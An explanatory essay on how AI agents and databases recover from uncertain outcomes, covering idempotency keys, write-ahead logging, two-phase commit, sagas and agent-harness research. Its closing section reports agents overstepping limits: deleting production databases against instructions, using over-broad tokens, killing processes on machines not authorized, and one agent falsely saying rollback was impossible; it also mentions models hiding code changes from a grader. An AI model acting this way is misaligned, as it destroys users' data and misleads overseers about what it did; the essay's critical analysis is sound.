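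The main experiment gave models the original request's key and full rules for using it, and sometimes added a second, useless key. With no second key, GPT-5.6 Luna used the right one in all 40 trials. When the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the right key in 39 of 40. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10, used the wrong one in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, were right every time. The test had only four tasks and gives little evidence of how often agents encounter a stray key, but it supports Li's conclusion that a key protects only if it stays the same. It is also another reason to let the harness manage the key.

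A model's answer to a single question also may not predict what it does over a whole task. In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol made one decision at a time and declined to retry on weak evidence in all 128 trials. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated 65% of late writes. The two results aren't directly comparable because the settings and instructions differed, but a developer who tested the model only with single questions could easily conclude that it was safe.

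### Checks that change something

The checks in *Verified Tool Calls* are read-only, but some checks change the system. For example, an agent that isn't sure whether a payment service is working might charge the customer $1 to find out. This test charge would appear on the customer's statement, and if it timed out too, the agent would have two unknown outcomes. If the test charge succeeded, the agent would know that the service works now, but not what happened to the $1,200.

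Resending a request with its original key is a useful check while the service still has the key stored, because the service either returns the earlier result or makes the charge that was needed anyway. Once Stripe has deleted the key, the same request can charge the customer again. If Adyen's key store becomes unavailable, Adyen returns a temporary error and suggests either pausing or sending requests without a key. Sending requests without a key may be reasonable for new payments, but it is dangerous for a payment whose outcome is unknown.

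A check can also destroy evidence. After a write was lost on Linux, PostgreSQL's second call to `fsync` returned success because the operating system had already reported the error once. An agent can lose information in a similar way when it reads a message from a queue or clears an error log to see whether the error returns, so it should first save a copy of whatever the check will remove.

Some services offer conditional writes, which are safer to retry. In Limbo, an agent can ask the ticket service to change a ticket's status to "resolved" only if the status is still "open". If the first attempt worked, the service rejects the retry. If it didn't, the retry makes the change. The agent should use such a write as a check only if it wants the change to happen, because it can't know in advance whether the write will go through.

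Where a service offers neither keys nor conditional writes, the sender has to decide beforehand whether a duplicate request or a missed one would be worse. For software that resumes after an interruption, AWS recommends running a step at least once if repeating it is harmless. For a card charge or a one-off text message, it recommends at most one attempt, with automatic retries turned off. This avoids charging the customer twice, but if the attempt is interrupted, someone has to find out whether the customer has paid.

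## How databases recover from an unknown state

When a database restarts after a power cut, it is unclear at first which of its latest changes reached the disk. An agent in that position would have to query other systems or ask someone, but a database can usually find out from its own files because it records each change in a log that survives the crash.

Databases group changes into transactions. X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing* (1991), an industry standard, defines a transaction as a complete unit of work that the system must be able to roll back, or undo, if something fails. Marking an invoice as paid and reducing the customer's debt might be one transaction, because making only one change would leave the accounts wrong. Committing a transaction makes its changes permanent. After a crash, the database should contain every change from committed transactions and none from the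 others.

Databases store data in blocks called pages. To save time, many change a page in memory and copy it to disk later, either before or after the transaction commits. After a crash erases the memory, the disk may lack some committed changes and contain changes from unfinished transactions.

### Write-ahead logging

The usual protection is write-ahead logging, which PostgreSQL also uses. Mohan, Haderle and colleagues (1992), in *ARIES*, describe a recovery method of this kind that IBM used in several of its databases. It follows two rules:

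- Before a changed page replaces the old version on the disk, the disk must already hold the log records needed to undo the change.
- Before a transaction counts as committed, the disk must hold the log records needed to redo its changes, and a record of the commit itself.

The database can therefore use the log to remove an uncommitted change that reached the disk, and to restore a committed one that didn't. This works only if the disk holds what the operating system reports as written, which wasn't true in the PostgreSQL `fsync` case.

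### Recovering with ARIES

Suppose transaction T1 records Ana's payment of $1,200, while T2 closes Ben's account and writes off the $300 he owes. The database crashes when the log on the disk contains these records:

| Number | Transaction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Checkpoint: no transactions in progress, all pages saved |
| 2 | T1 | Page A: change Ana's invoice from "unpaid" to "paid" |
| 3 | T2 | Page A: change Ben's invoice from "unpaid" to "canceled" |
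| 4 | T2 | Page B: subtract $300 from Ben's debt |
| 5 | T1 | Page B: subtract $1,200 from Ana's debt |
| 6 | T1 | Commit |
| 7 | T2 | Page C: change Ben's account from "open" to "closed" |

Each page also stores the number of the latest log record that the database has applied to it. Suppose the database wrote page A to disk after applying record 3, so the copy on disk has the number 3. It has not written pages B and C to disk since the checkpoint, so their copies have the number 0. On disk, Ana still owes $1,200, although T1 committed, and Ben's invoice is canceled, although T2 did not commit.

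ARIES starts with an analysis pass, which reads the log forward from the last checkpoint. It finds that T1 committed and T2 didn't. It also lists the pages that may be out of date on disk, with the earliest log record whose change each page may be missing: record 2 for page A, 4 for page B and 7 for page C.

The redo pass then starts at record 2 and brings every page to its state at the moment of the crash. It repeats a change only if

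page number < record number

Page A's number is 3, so it already includes records 2 and 3, and the database skips both. Page B's number is 0, so the database subtracts $300 from Ben's debt and sets the page's number to 4, then subtracts $1,200 from Ana's debt and sets the page's number to 5. On page C, the database closes Ben's account and sets the page's number to 7.

The number stored on each page makes the redo pass safe to repeat. If the power fails again just after the two subtractions, page B may or may not have reached the disk. If it did, the page on disk has the number 5, and the next redo pass skips both changes. If it didn't, the page on disk still has the number 0, and the pass makes both changes again. Subtracting $300 is not idempotent on its own, but checking the number makes it so, much as an idempotency key does for a charge. This works because the number is part of the page,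 so it reaches the disk together with the data, provided that the disk never writes only part of a page.

The database repeats T2's changes before undoing them because skipping them could cause an error. If the database skipped record 4 and repeated record 5, page B would carry the number 5, as if it included both changes. Undoing record 4 would then add $300 to a debt that the database had never reduced, and Ben would owe $600.

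In the undo pass, the database works backward through the changes of every unfinished transaction. It logs each reversal in a compensation log record, which also identifies the next change to undo:

| Number | Transaction | Compensation log record | Next to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | T2 | Page C: change Ben's account back to "open" | 4 |
| 9 | T2 | Page B: add $300 to Ben's debt | 3 |
| 10 | T2 | Page A: change Ben's invoice back to "unpaid" | none |

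Finally, the database logs that T2 has ended. Ana's payment is complete, and Ben's records are as they were before T2 began.

If a crash interrupts recovery, recovery can resume. Suppose the power fails when record 9 has reached the disk but record 10 has not. The next redo pass treats records 8 and 9 like any other changes and repeats them only on pages that lack them. The undo pass then finds from record 9 that record 3 is next and continues from there, so Ben's $300 debt is restored only once. Some earlier systems undid the same change several times, or undid their own reversals, which, according to Mohan and colleagues, caused "severe problems in real-life customer situations".

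Undoing a change needs at most one compensation log record, however many times recovery crashes. A database can therefore reserve enough log space to undo every transaction in progress. An agent could similarly reserve some of its allotted time and tool calls for cleanup.

ARIES postpones some destructive actions, such as erasing a file, until the transaction is certain to commit. Undoing the deletion would require logging the file's entire contents, which would take a lot of space, so the database logs the deletion as pending instead. If the database crashes after the commit is certain but before it deletes the file, recovery finishes the deletion. An agent can also postpone actions it can't undo, for example by sending a receipt only after it knows that the charge went through.

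### Two-phase commit

A single database can recover alone because its own log shows whether each transaction committed. Separate logs are not enough when a transaction changes two databases, such as one that holds a company's invoices and another that holds its ledger. Each database could recover correctly from its own log, and one could still commit the transaction while the other aborts it.

Two-phase commit makes them agree. A separate program, the coordinator, manages the decision:

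1. The coordinator asks each database to prepare.
2. A database that can commit saves everything it needs to carry out either outcome, and votes yes. A database that can't commit rolls back and votes no.
3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator saves a decision to commit and tells the databases to do so. If any vote is no, or doesn't arrive in time, it tells them to roll back.

Until a database votes to commit a transaction, it can roll the transaction back on its own. After that, it must follow the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator crashes before sending that decision, the transaction is in doubt.

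Suppose the ledger database has voted yes and then hears nothing. The invoice database might also have voted yes and been told to commit before the coordinator crashed, or it might have voted no and rolled back. The ledger database should commit in the first case and roll back in the second, but it has the same evidence in both, so it has to block, which means waiting until it learns the decision. Asking the invoice database may help, but not if that database has also voted yes and heard nothing. Gray and Lamport (2004) point out in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* that if the coordinator fails after every participant has voted yes, the participants can't tell what it decided.

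A blocked transaction can also hold up other work, because the database keeps its locks on the records that the transaction changed. Restarting the database doesn't release them. ARIES takes the locks again during recovery to stop other transactions from using changes that may still be undone.

Adding a backup coordinator is difficult because the databases might receive contradictory instructions from two machines that are both acting as coordinator. Gray and Lamport solve this with Paxos Commit, which uses 2F + 1 coordinators and can make progress as long as F + 1 of them are working. Three coordinators can therefore survive one failure, and five can survive two. If too many fail, the databases still have to wait for a decision. A theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson implies that if messages can take any amount of time, no deterministic method can both keep the databases consistent and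 guarantee a decision after even one failure.

When only one database has anything to change, the coordinator can skip the vote and leave the decision to that database. X/Open warns that the coordinator may then have no record of the outcome after some failures. An agent faces the same problem when its one-step card charge times out.

### Forcing a decision

Waiting can disrupt a business that needs the locked records all day. A database or its administrator may therefore commit or roll back an in-doubt transaction without the coordinator. This is called a heuristic decision, and it is essentially a guess. Sybase, a database maker, gives the example of an administrator who commits a database's part of a transaction that the coordinator later asks to abort.

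X/Open defined codes for reporting these decisions as part of XA, its interface between coordinators and databases, which ISO/IEC (1996) also published as an international standard. A database can return them when the coordinator finally tells it to commit:

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | XA_HEURMIX | The database committed some of its work and rolled back the rest |
| 6 | XA_HEURRB | It had already decided to roll back |
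| 7 | XA_HEURCOM | It had already decided to commit |
| 8 | XA_HEURHAZ | Because of a failure, it may have completed the work on its own |

If the invoice database commits and the ledger database returns XA_HEURRB, the invoice is paid but the ledger contains no payment. Neither database can fix this alone. Red Hat's *About Heuristic Outcomes* warns that heuristic decisions can damage a system's integrity and usually need a human to resolve them, and it advises programmers not to write code that relies on them. They are still used, however. Progress's *Understanding Heuristic Completion*, updated in April 2026, explains how an administrator can force the outcome of a prepared transaction.

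The standard makes bad guesses visible, though it doesn't prevent them. A database must report every heuristic decision, even one that matches the coordinator's, and keep a record of it until the coordinator permits the record's deletion. After a failure, the coordinator can request a list of all transactions the database has prepared or heuristically completed.

An agent that resends a timed-out charge without an idempotency key is also forcing an outcome, but usually without keeping such records. Its harness could keep a list of unknown outcomes and remove an entry only after evidence shows what happened or a person resolves it.

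### Fencing

A different problem arises when one machine has to take over from another that has stopped responding but may still be running. ClusterLabs' *Why Is Fencing Necessary?* describes what engineers call a split brain, which can happen if the other machines assume that the unresponsive one is down. A second copy of the database starts while the first is still running, and both write to the same data and corrupt it.

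The solution, called fencing, is to cut off the old machine's ability to write before the new one starts. Red Hat's *Fencing Overview* defines it as disconnecting a machine from shared storage. Nobody has to find out whether the old machine was still running, because it can do no further damage to the shared data. Fencing doesn't undo what the old machine already wrote, so the new one still has to run recovery.

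Fencing must work without the old machine's cooperation. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* rules out methods that depend on the machine being active, such as logging in to it over a network, because a machine that needs fencing may not respond. Asking an agent in a chat to stop, as Summer Yue did, has a similar weakness because it relies on the agent to cooperate.

Storage can also reject late writes itself, using numbers called fencing tokens. In an example from Hazelcast, a maker of data storage software, a client gets a lock with token 1 and then freezes. The lock expires, and a second client gets it with token 2. When the first client resumes and tries to write, the storage rejects the write because token 1 is out of date. According to a note on the same problem from etcd, a data store that can manage locks, the storage has to check the tokens. The lock alone is not enough, since a frozen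 client can't notice that its lock has expired.

For an agent, fencing might mean revoking its passwords and access keys before starting a replacement. Stopping the model may not be enough. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test of this on Crewroom, a harness that Joshi built. In all three runs, when a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion. A replacement that trusted the message could have repeated the command while the original was still running.

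Revoking an access key may not stop a charge that the payment service has already accepted, because the service may check the key when a request arrives and carry out the request later. The replacement agent then doesn't know whether the charge went through, and neither did the agent it replaced.

### Logging an agent's intentions

Recovery from a log requires that the database record each change before making it permanent, that no change bypass the log, and that the system be closed. In a closed system, nothing outside the database alters its data, and nobody outside acts on unfinished work. An agent that emails customers and calls a payment service can meet the logging condition quite easily.

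*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Meta that saves each intended action to a log before carrying it out. The log takes little storage. A 30-second programming task produced about 80 kilobytes, including 70 kilobytes of the model's standing instructions. The harness allows only one intended action in progress at a time, so after a crash at most one action has an uncertain outcome.

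The log is enough to restore the agent's side of the work. A model may answer differently if asked the same question again, so *LogAct* saves the model's outputs and reuses them. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves tool results and returns them instead of running the tools again. *L3M* (2026) also saves the agent's next step before starting it, so a restarted harness can continue from where it stopped.

Effects outside the agent are harder to recover. If the log records an intention to charge $1,200 but no result, the agent can't tell from the log whether the charge went through. ARIES would compare the log record's number with the number on the page, but a payment service has no such number unless the request carried an idempotency key or another identifier that the agent can look up, so the log should contain that identifier. Email may allow no equivalent check, because the recipient's mail server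 isn't required to recognize a second copy as a duplicate.

Joshi's harness logs each call before the tool runs. If it finds no result after a crash, it sends the model the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". This advice is sound if the reply was lost, but not if the request is still in flight. Some other harnesses refuse new messages until the user has acknowledged the interrupted work, much as an in-doubt database waits for its coordinator. Joshi's log survives a harness crash but may not survive a power cut, because the harness doesn't force each entry to disk.

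*LogAct* relies on the model for recovery. After a restart, the model reads the log, proposes commands to inspect the system, and then proposes either finishing or undoing the interrupted action. The harness does not rerun the action on restart, and the model's proposals go through the same approval process as any other action. In one test, an agent took over a slow job calculating checksums for files and finished it without repeating any work. But calculating a checksum twice does no harm, so this test doesn't show how well the method would handle a half-sent batch of emails. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean state after recovery.

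### Writes outside the log and outside the agent's control

The requirement that every write pass through the log is harder for an agent to meet. In a database, the same software makes and logs each change. But an agent may run a script that emails 500 customers, and the harness will log only one action. If the script stops partway, the log won't show who has received the email. The script would have to log each message before sending it. A tool that automatically retries failed requests can also have effects that the agent's log doesn't record.

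Even with complete logging, other services, users and scheduled jobs usually change the agent's environment too. Balakrishnan and colleagues first assume that only the agent changes it, but later drop that assumption for this reason. They suggest approving an action only if it includes protection against such changes, for example a lock and a conditional write. This works for a record in a database that supports it, but a lock cannot stop a customer from reading an email and acting on it.

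Locks also make undo effective in a database, because they can keep other transactions from relying on T2's changes until T2 has finished. When the database reopens Ben's account, nobody has acted on its closure. If an agent had emailed Ben that his account was closed, he might already have moved to a competitor. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction for agents that either meets its conditions and commits, or has its effects rolled back or compensated for so that "no invalid side effects remain". An agent can satisfy this definition for a folder of files that only it uses, but for an email it can at best send a correction.

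An agent can still do much of its work inside a database. In the running example, it could mark the invoice as paid and add the receipt to a list of emails to send, all in one transaction. A separate program would then send the emails. If the transaction rolled back, no receipt would go out, and if it committed, the receipt would stay on the list even if the agent crashed. But the program could crash after sending an email and before recording that it had, and would then have to risk sending the email twice or not at all. The agent also has to make the charge before this transaction begins, and the payment service will not roll it back if the transaction fails.

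## Undoing and compensating outside a database

A database can roll back an unfinished transaction because it controls everything the transaction changed. No single system controls a task that charges a card, updates a record and sends an email through three separate services, so the agent can only compensate for earlier actions by taking further ones, such as issuing a refund. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem worked out a way to organize compensating actions for database transactions so long that other users couldn't wait for them to finish. They called a transaction organized this way a saga.

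A saga is a series of steps T₁, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect permanently as soon as it finishes. Each step has a compensating step, C₁, …, Cₙ, that reverses its effect as far as possible. If step Tⱼ fails, the full sequence of actions is

T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) explains that a saga's compensations run from the last step to the first. The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a saga that opened an account and then charged it has to refund the charge before closing the account.

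The running example looks like this as a saga:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Charge the customer $1,200 | Refund $1,200 |
| Mark the invoice as paid | Mark it as unpaid |
| Email a receipt | None |

Suppose the charge goes through but the update to the record then fails. In backward recovery, the agent compensates for the completed steps, in this case by refunding the customer. In forward recovery, it continues from where it stopped and retries the update until it works. Forward recovery is better here because the customer owes the money and would have to be charged again after a refund. Backward recovery makes more sense if the task can no longer succeed, for example because a colleague has canceled the invoice. To recover forward, the agent needs a reliable record of how far it got, and the remaining steps must be safe to repeat.

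The receipt can't be recalled, so the agent should send it last. Every earlier step can be compensated for, and no later step can fail and make the receipt wrong. This order doesn't work for a task with two irreversible steps, since only one can be last.

### When a compensation goes wrong

A saga assumes that each step either finished or had no effect. A charge that times out breaks this assumption. If the agent requests a refund to be safe and no charge exists yet, the payment service will reject the request, and a charge that is still being processed can go through afterwards. Sending the customer $1,200 without linking it to a charge would be worse, because the company would lose the money if the charge never went through.

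A lost reply can also leave the agent without information it needs to compensate. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of canceling a flight, which requires the confirmation number from the reply to the booking. An agent that never got this reply can't cancel the flight unless it can look up the booking some other way, for example by an identifier it attached to the booking request.

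Compensation can also fail. If a refund times out, the agent can safely retry it with an idempotency key. But if the customer has closed the card account, retrying won't help, and the task remains half undone. When a compensation fails, Perera and colleagues' software stops and reports the failure to the user, which is sensible because someone may have to find another way to return the money.

Even a successful compensation can come too late. While the invoice was marked as paid, a colleague may have shipped the goods, and marking it as unpaid won't bring them back. A saga normally runs without a database's locks, so other people can act on the result of each step as soon as it finishes.

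### Compensation in agent systems

Few researchers have worked on rollback for agents that keep information between sessions. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of such agents, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back decisions affected by stored state. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the state became corrupted, or what resources it required. 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information. The counts cover research works, including benchmarks and surveys, so they don't show what share of deployed agents can roll back. Ding and colleagues call them scoping estimates, and because they searched specifically for work on rollback, its true share of the literature may be even smaller.

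Programmers usually write a saga's compensations in advance for a fixed series of steps. An agent often chooses its steps as it goes, so its developers can't plan for every sequence. Chang and Geng's SagaLLM has language models plan a task together with its compensations. It records which steps depend on which others and the condition for each dependency. If a flight booking fails, it can use these dependencies to find the hotel and train bookings to cancel. This works only if every step has a compensating action and the recorded dependencies are correct.

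Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensation and its inputs, and to write the code that uses them. They also warn that an unexpected failure can start a resource-intensive cycle of replanning. Their alternative, RAC, logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. It looks for each compensation in the tool's definition, then in settings supplied by the developer, and uses a language model only if both are missing. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and text processed than recovery methods based on language models.

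However, if RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool by default as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a search but dangerous for sending email, which has no compensation because its effect is permanent. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this default may need more work. RAC's automatic retries could also create duplicates when a request has no idempotency key.

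### Holding back irreversible actions

Atomix, a system by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), delays actions that it can't undo. Software between the agent and each tool classifies the tool's effects. Atomix carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, and reports to the agent only that they are queued. In the running example, it would make the charge and update the record, but release the receipt only when the whole group of actions was ready to commit.

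The group also has to wait for earlier work on the same things. Atomix numbers groups in order. For each resource *r*, such as a customer's record, the harness keeps a number called frontier(r). It raises this number to *e* only when every group numbered below *e* that uses the resource has finished. A group T with number e(T) can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T)

for every resource it has read or changed. If another agent started canceling the invoice earlier, the receipt has to wait for it to finish. If the invoice then changes, Atomix abandons the group and discards the receipt.

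Mohammadi and colleagues made tasks fail 500 times at a point where an email should no longer go out. Atomix sent no emails, an ordinary saga sent 400, and a method that restarted from a saved checkpoint sent 200. The tasks failed for five reasons, 100 times each, and the saga sent the email for four of them, so its 80% failure rate depends on which reasons were chosen. Two older methods also sent no emails but needed more code for each tool. In a separate test without failures, every method sent all 500 emails.

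The evidence that Atomix helps agents finish tasks is weaker. In a retail simulation where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving stray effects, compared with 16 (53%) for agents that restarted from checkpoints. The other methods managed at most 7%.

Atomix can delay an action only if the call goes through its software and has the right label. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. The harness also has to know when earlier work has finished. An agent can easily delay a receipt, but not an email whose reply it needs before it can continue. If a task has two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release one before the other, so only one may get done. In that case, it records what happened and passes the problem to an operator, as it does when a compensation fails.

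An agent can also check how well it could undo an action before taking it. POLAR, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), gives each step a score φ from 0 for irreversible to 1 for fully reversible, based on rules that people write for each tool. The score of a sequence π is that of its least reversible step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over the steps *u* needed to undo π

If refunding a charge loses a tenth of its value in fees, the charge might score 0.9 and pass POLAR's threshold of 0.8. A sequence that also sends a receipt would score 0, so POLAR would block it.

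Blocking every irreversible action also blocks useful ones. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It improved task scores in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. The best model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and its retail score from 0.38 to 0.17, though weaker models often did better on airline tasks with POLAR. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so it may still be worthwhile where mistakes are serious.

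### Rolling back part of a task

Redoing a whole task because of one bad step can waste a lot of work, but rolling back only that step can leave later ones wrong. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes meeting times, picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data then turns out to be out of date. The software can easily restore the first part and run it again, but the invitations may be for a time the assistant would not have proposed with current data.

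DART rolls back a part of a task only if it can find a suitable checkpoint. It applies four tests to each candidate:

- The software can identify exactly which part failed.
- The checkpoint falls where that part has finished a stage and produced complete results for the next one.
- Restarting from there repeats only that part of the task.
- The rules for its effects allow a rollback, so it doesn't cross a forbidden irreversible action.

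DART then checks whether any completed later work has used the results that a partial rollback would discard. If so, it blocks the rollback and reruns the whole task. In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, it allowed 35 and blocked 12. Yang and colleagues judged all 35 safe and found no needless blocks. In one set of scheduling tasks, DART repeated one action, while a full rerun repeated 29. Restarting the failed part from its beginning didn't work at all.

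People have to write and review the rules about results and effects in advance, and DART doesn't look for failures that produce no signal. Its fallback, rerunning the whole task, is also less safe than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it "always safe but wasteful". Rerunning the calendar task would leave the old invitations in people's inboxes and send new ones, so the assistant would have to cancel the old meeting first.

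STRATUS, which uses agents to deal with faults in cloud services, undoes attempted fixes that leave the system in a worse state. According to Kang and colleagues, it saves a checkpoint before each attempt and keeps a list of the actions taken. It then measures the severity of the problem, and if the severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the actions. This is useful when the cause of a fault is unclear, because STRATUS can reverse a failed fix without identifying why it failed. But the actions have to be reversible, and the measure of severity has to include the damage that matters. If an agent cleared an alarm by deleting a queue of unprocessed orders, the measured severity might fall even though the orders were lost.

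### When a restored agent changes its request

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint also erases its memory of what happened afterward. This can help if the environment is restored to the same point. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores both but keeps notes on what the agent learned from the failed attempt. The notes leave out claims about the current state. For example, they could include that a command needs an existing folder, but not that the folder exists, since the rollback may have removed it. Average success rates rose by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks whose environments could be restored.

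Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't restore the payment service it used. Suppose the agent charges a customer and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the charge. The agent no longer remembers the charge, so it makes it again. Conventional software would probably send an identical request, which the service might recognize as a repeat, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new request may differ from the old one, so a key calculated from the original text may not match. If the description changes from "March consulting" to "Consulting, March", the key changes too, and the service treats the request as a new charge.

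Users have seen agents repeat actions. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on this weakness in checkpoints, cites a bug report titled "Agent calls tools twice after permission approval".

A list of past calls kept outside the agent's memory would help, but *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns against relying on it alone. Matching requests by their contents would catch most duplicates, but it could also block legitimate repeats, such as a customer adding $20 to an account twice. It would also miss an action that is wrong the first time, for example if a restored agent deletes a file that the original run never touched. The researchers recommend limiting what an agent may write during recovery and comparing the final state with the task, though they did not test these measures.

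Another option is to identify a payment by its purpose instead of its wording. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent tries to pay a $250 hotel deposit a second time, with a new idempotency key. The software detects that the request is for the same deposit on the same booking, so it rejects the payment or sends it for review. This works only if someone has defined what counts as the same obligation, which would be harder for a bill that customers can pay in installments.

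Restoring an agent's memory often doesn't fix the original problem. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It classified 35 as failures where restoring the agents' own state would have been enough, and 56 as errors in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Most of the tasks involved answering questions, so restoring memory may help even less when an agent has changed things outside itself.

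### Measuring recovery with UndoBench

In UndoBench, published in October 2026, Sah, Sah and colleagues tested whether agents could recover from a fault in tasks that they could otherwise complete. They ran each task in pairs with the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. For pair *i*, let Cᵢ be 1 if the normal run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with a fault. The conditional recovery rate is

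Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

This is the share of faulted runs that succeeded, counting only pairs in which the agent could do the task without a fault. A run that duplicated an action counted as a failure.

The main study used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 12 tasks such as renewing a subscription and changing the structure of a database. In each faulted run, an action took effect but its reply got lost. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of the 2,880 normal runs, but recovered in 46.72% of the faulted runs whose paired normal run had succeeded.

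Sah and colleagues also tested two commercial models. The table shows success without a fault, followed by recovery rates for three methods:

| | Open models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a fault | 83.5% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Recovery by resending | 42.8% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Recovery with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| Recovery with a private journal | 43.9% | 22.1% | 21.7% |

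Resending a failed call up to three times produced duplicates in 53% of trials with the open models, 66% with Gemini and 51% with GLM. The researchers chose this retry rule, so these results don't show what the models would have done on their own. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In the main study, five tasks had no protection against repeats, and resending created a duplicate in all 400 trials of those tasks. With only 12 tasks, the advantage of keys over plain resending was not statistically significant.

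Keys had so little effect because only three of the 12 services recognized them. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognize keys, the commercial models recovered in 97% of cases and created no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures happened before the agent called any tool.

The private journal helped little because, like any log of an agent's intentions, it couldn't show whether the service had carried out a request. The method could not query the service and had no compensating actions, so on most tasks it simply retried a limited number of times. In a small scripted test on two tasks, the method could query the service, and it avoided a needless retry in all 40 cases. The test shows that the journal had lacked a query, but it involved no language model, so it doesn't show how well an agent would use one.

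Despite its name, UndoBench did not test undoing. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because the agents had no compensating actions available, and they did not study faults that occur during compensation.

The researchers tested faults at different points in an action. The next table gives recovery rates for the commercial models on the four tasks that a fault could interrupt halfway. After the main study, the researchers added the method of checking before a retry.

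| Method | Before the action | During the action | After the action, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Private journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If the fault occurred before the action ran, nothing had changed, so resending was safe and the other methods offered no advantage. If only the reply was missing, checking could often confirm that the action had worked.

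Faults during an action were much harder to recover from. A key for each call didn't help, because the agent had to repair a half-finished change, not just avoid repeating it. Checking first worked in only one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent had to start a new version of a cloud service and switch traffic to it. It found that the new version was already running, so it could go straight to switching traffic. In a Git task, the interrupted command had left behind a lock file that blocked further commands, and the agent didn't remove it. In a storage task, the query didn't show the partly uploaded file, so the agent uploaded it again.

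## Repairs by AI agents that destroy data

An agent that doesn't know what has gone wrong may guess at the cause and attempt a repair. Many repairs delete or overwrite something, such as a corrupted file or a broken server, so the agent can start again from a clean version. If the guess is wrong, the repair can destroy data that the original problem had left intact.

### Replit's agent and the empty queries

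In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the production database, which held the live data.

In an account that Lemkin posted online, the agent said it had panicked when database queries returned no data. It seems to have assumed that the database was broken and needed fixing at once. But a healthy database can also return an empty result, for example if the query searches the wrong table or the program is connected to a different database. The agent could have tested both explanations without changing anything, by looking up which database it was connected to and counting the rows in each table.

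The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. The false claim could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data or spent weeks rebuilding it. The agent should have looked for a saved earlier state before ruling out a rollback. If it couldn't tell whether one existed, it should have told Lemkin that it didn't know.

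The agent's explanation of its motives is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible apology whatever the cause. Its account of what it did can be evidence, because a user can compare it with the harness's log. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything", which is too strong for the parts that describe the agent's actions. When Anthropic (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarize the work in records of training sessions where Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader, it mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

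### PocketOS and the credential mismatch

In April 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. According to Wang and colleagues, who include the case in their study of 695 incidents, the deletion took about nine seconds and also removed every backup of the volume.

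The agent knew that some credentials didn't match and that Railway accepted its access token. The token was issued for managing web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete production data. The agent apparently assumed that a deletion during a staging task would affect only staging. It could have checked this by looking up which environment used the volume and where Railway kept the backups. A credential mismatch is a problem with access, so it gave the agent little reason to think that deleting stored data would help.

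### GPT-5.6 Sol and the wrong virtual machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware), which OpenAI calls machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a group of machines with its own set of names, and didn't find them. Without asking, it instead killed the processes running on machines 5, 6 and 7 and force-removed their worktrees, which are working copies of Git repositories. OpenAI does not report that the agent deleted the machines themselves.

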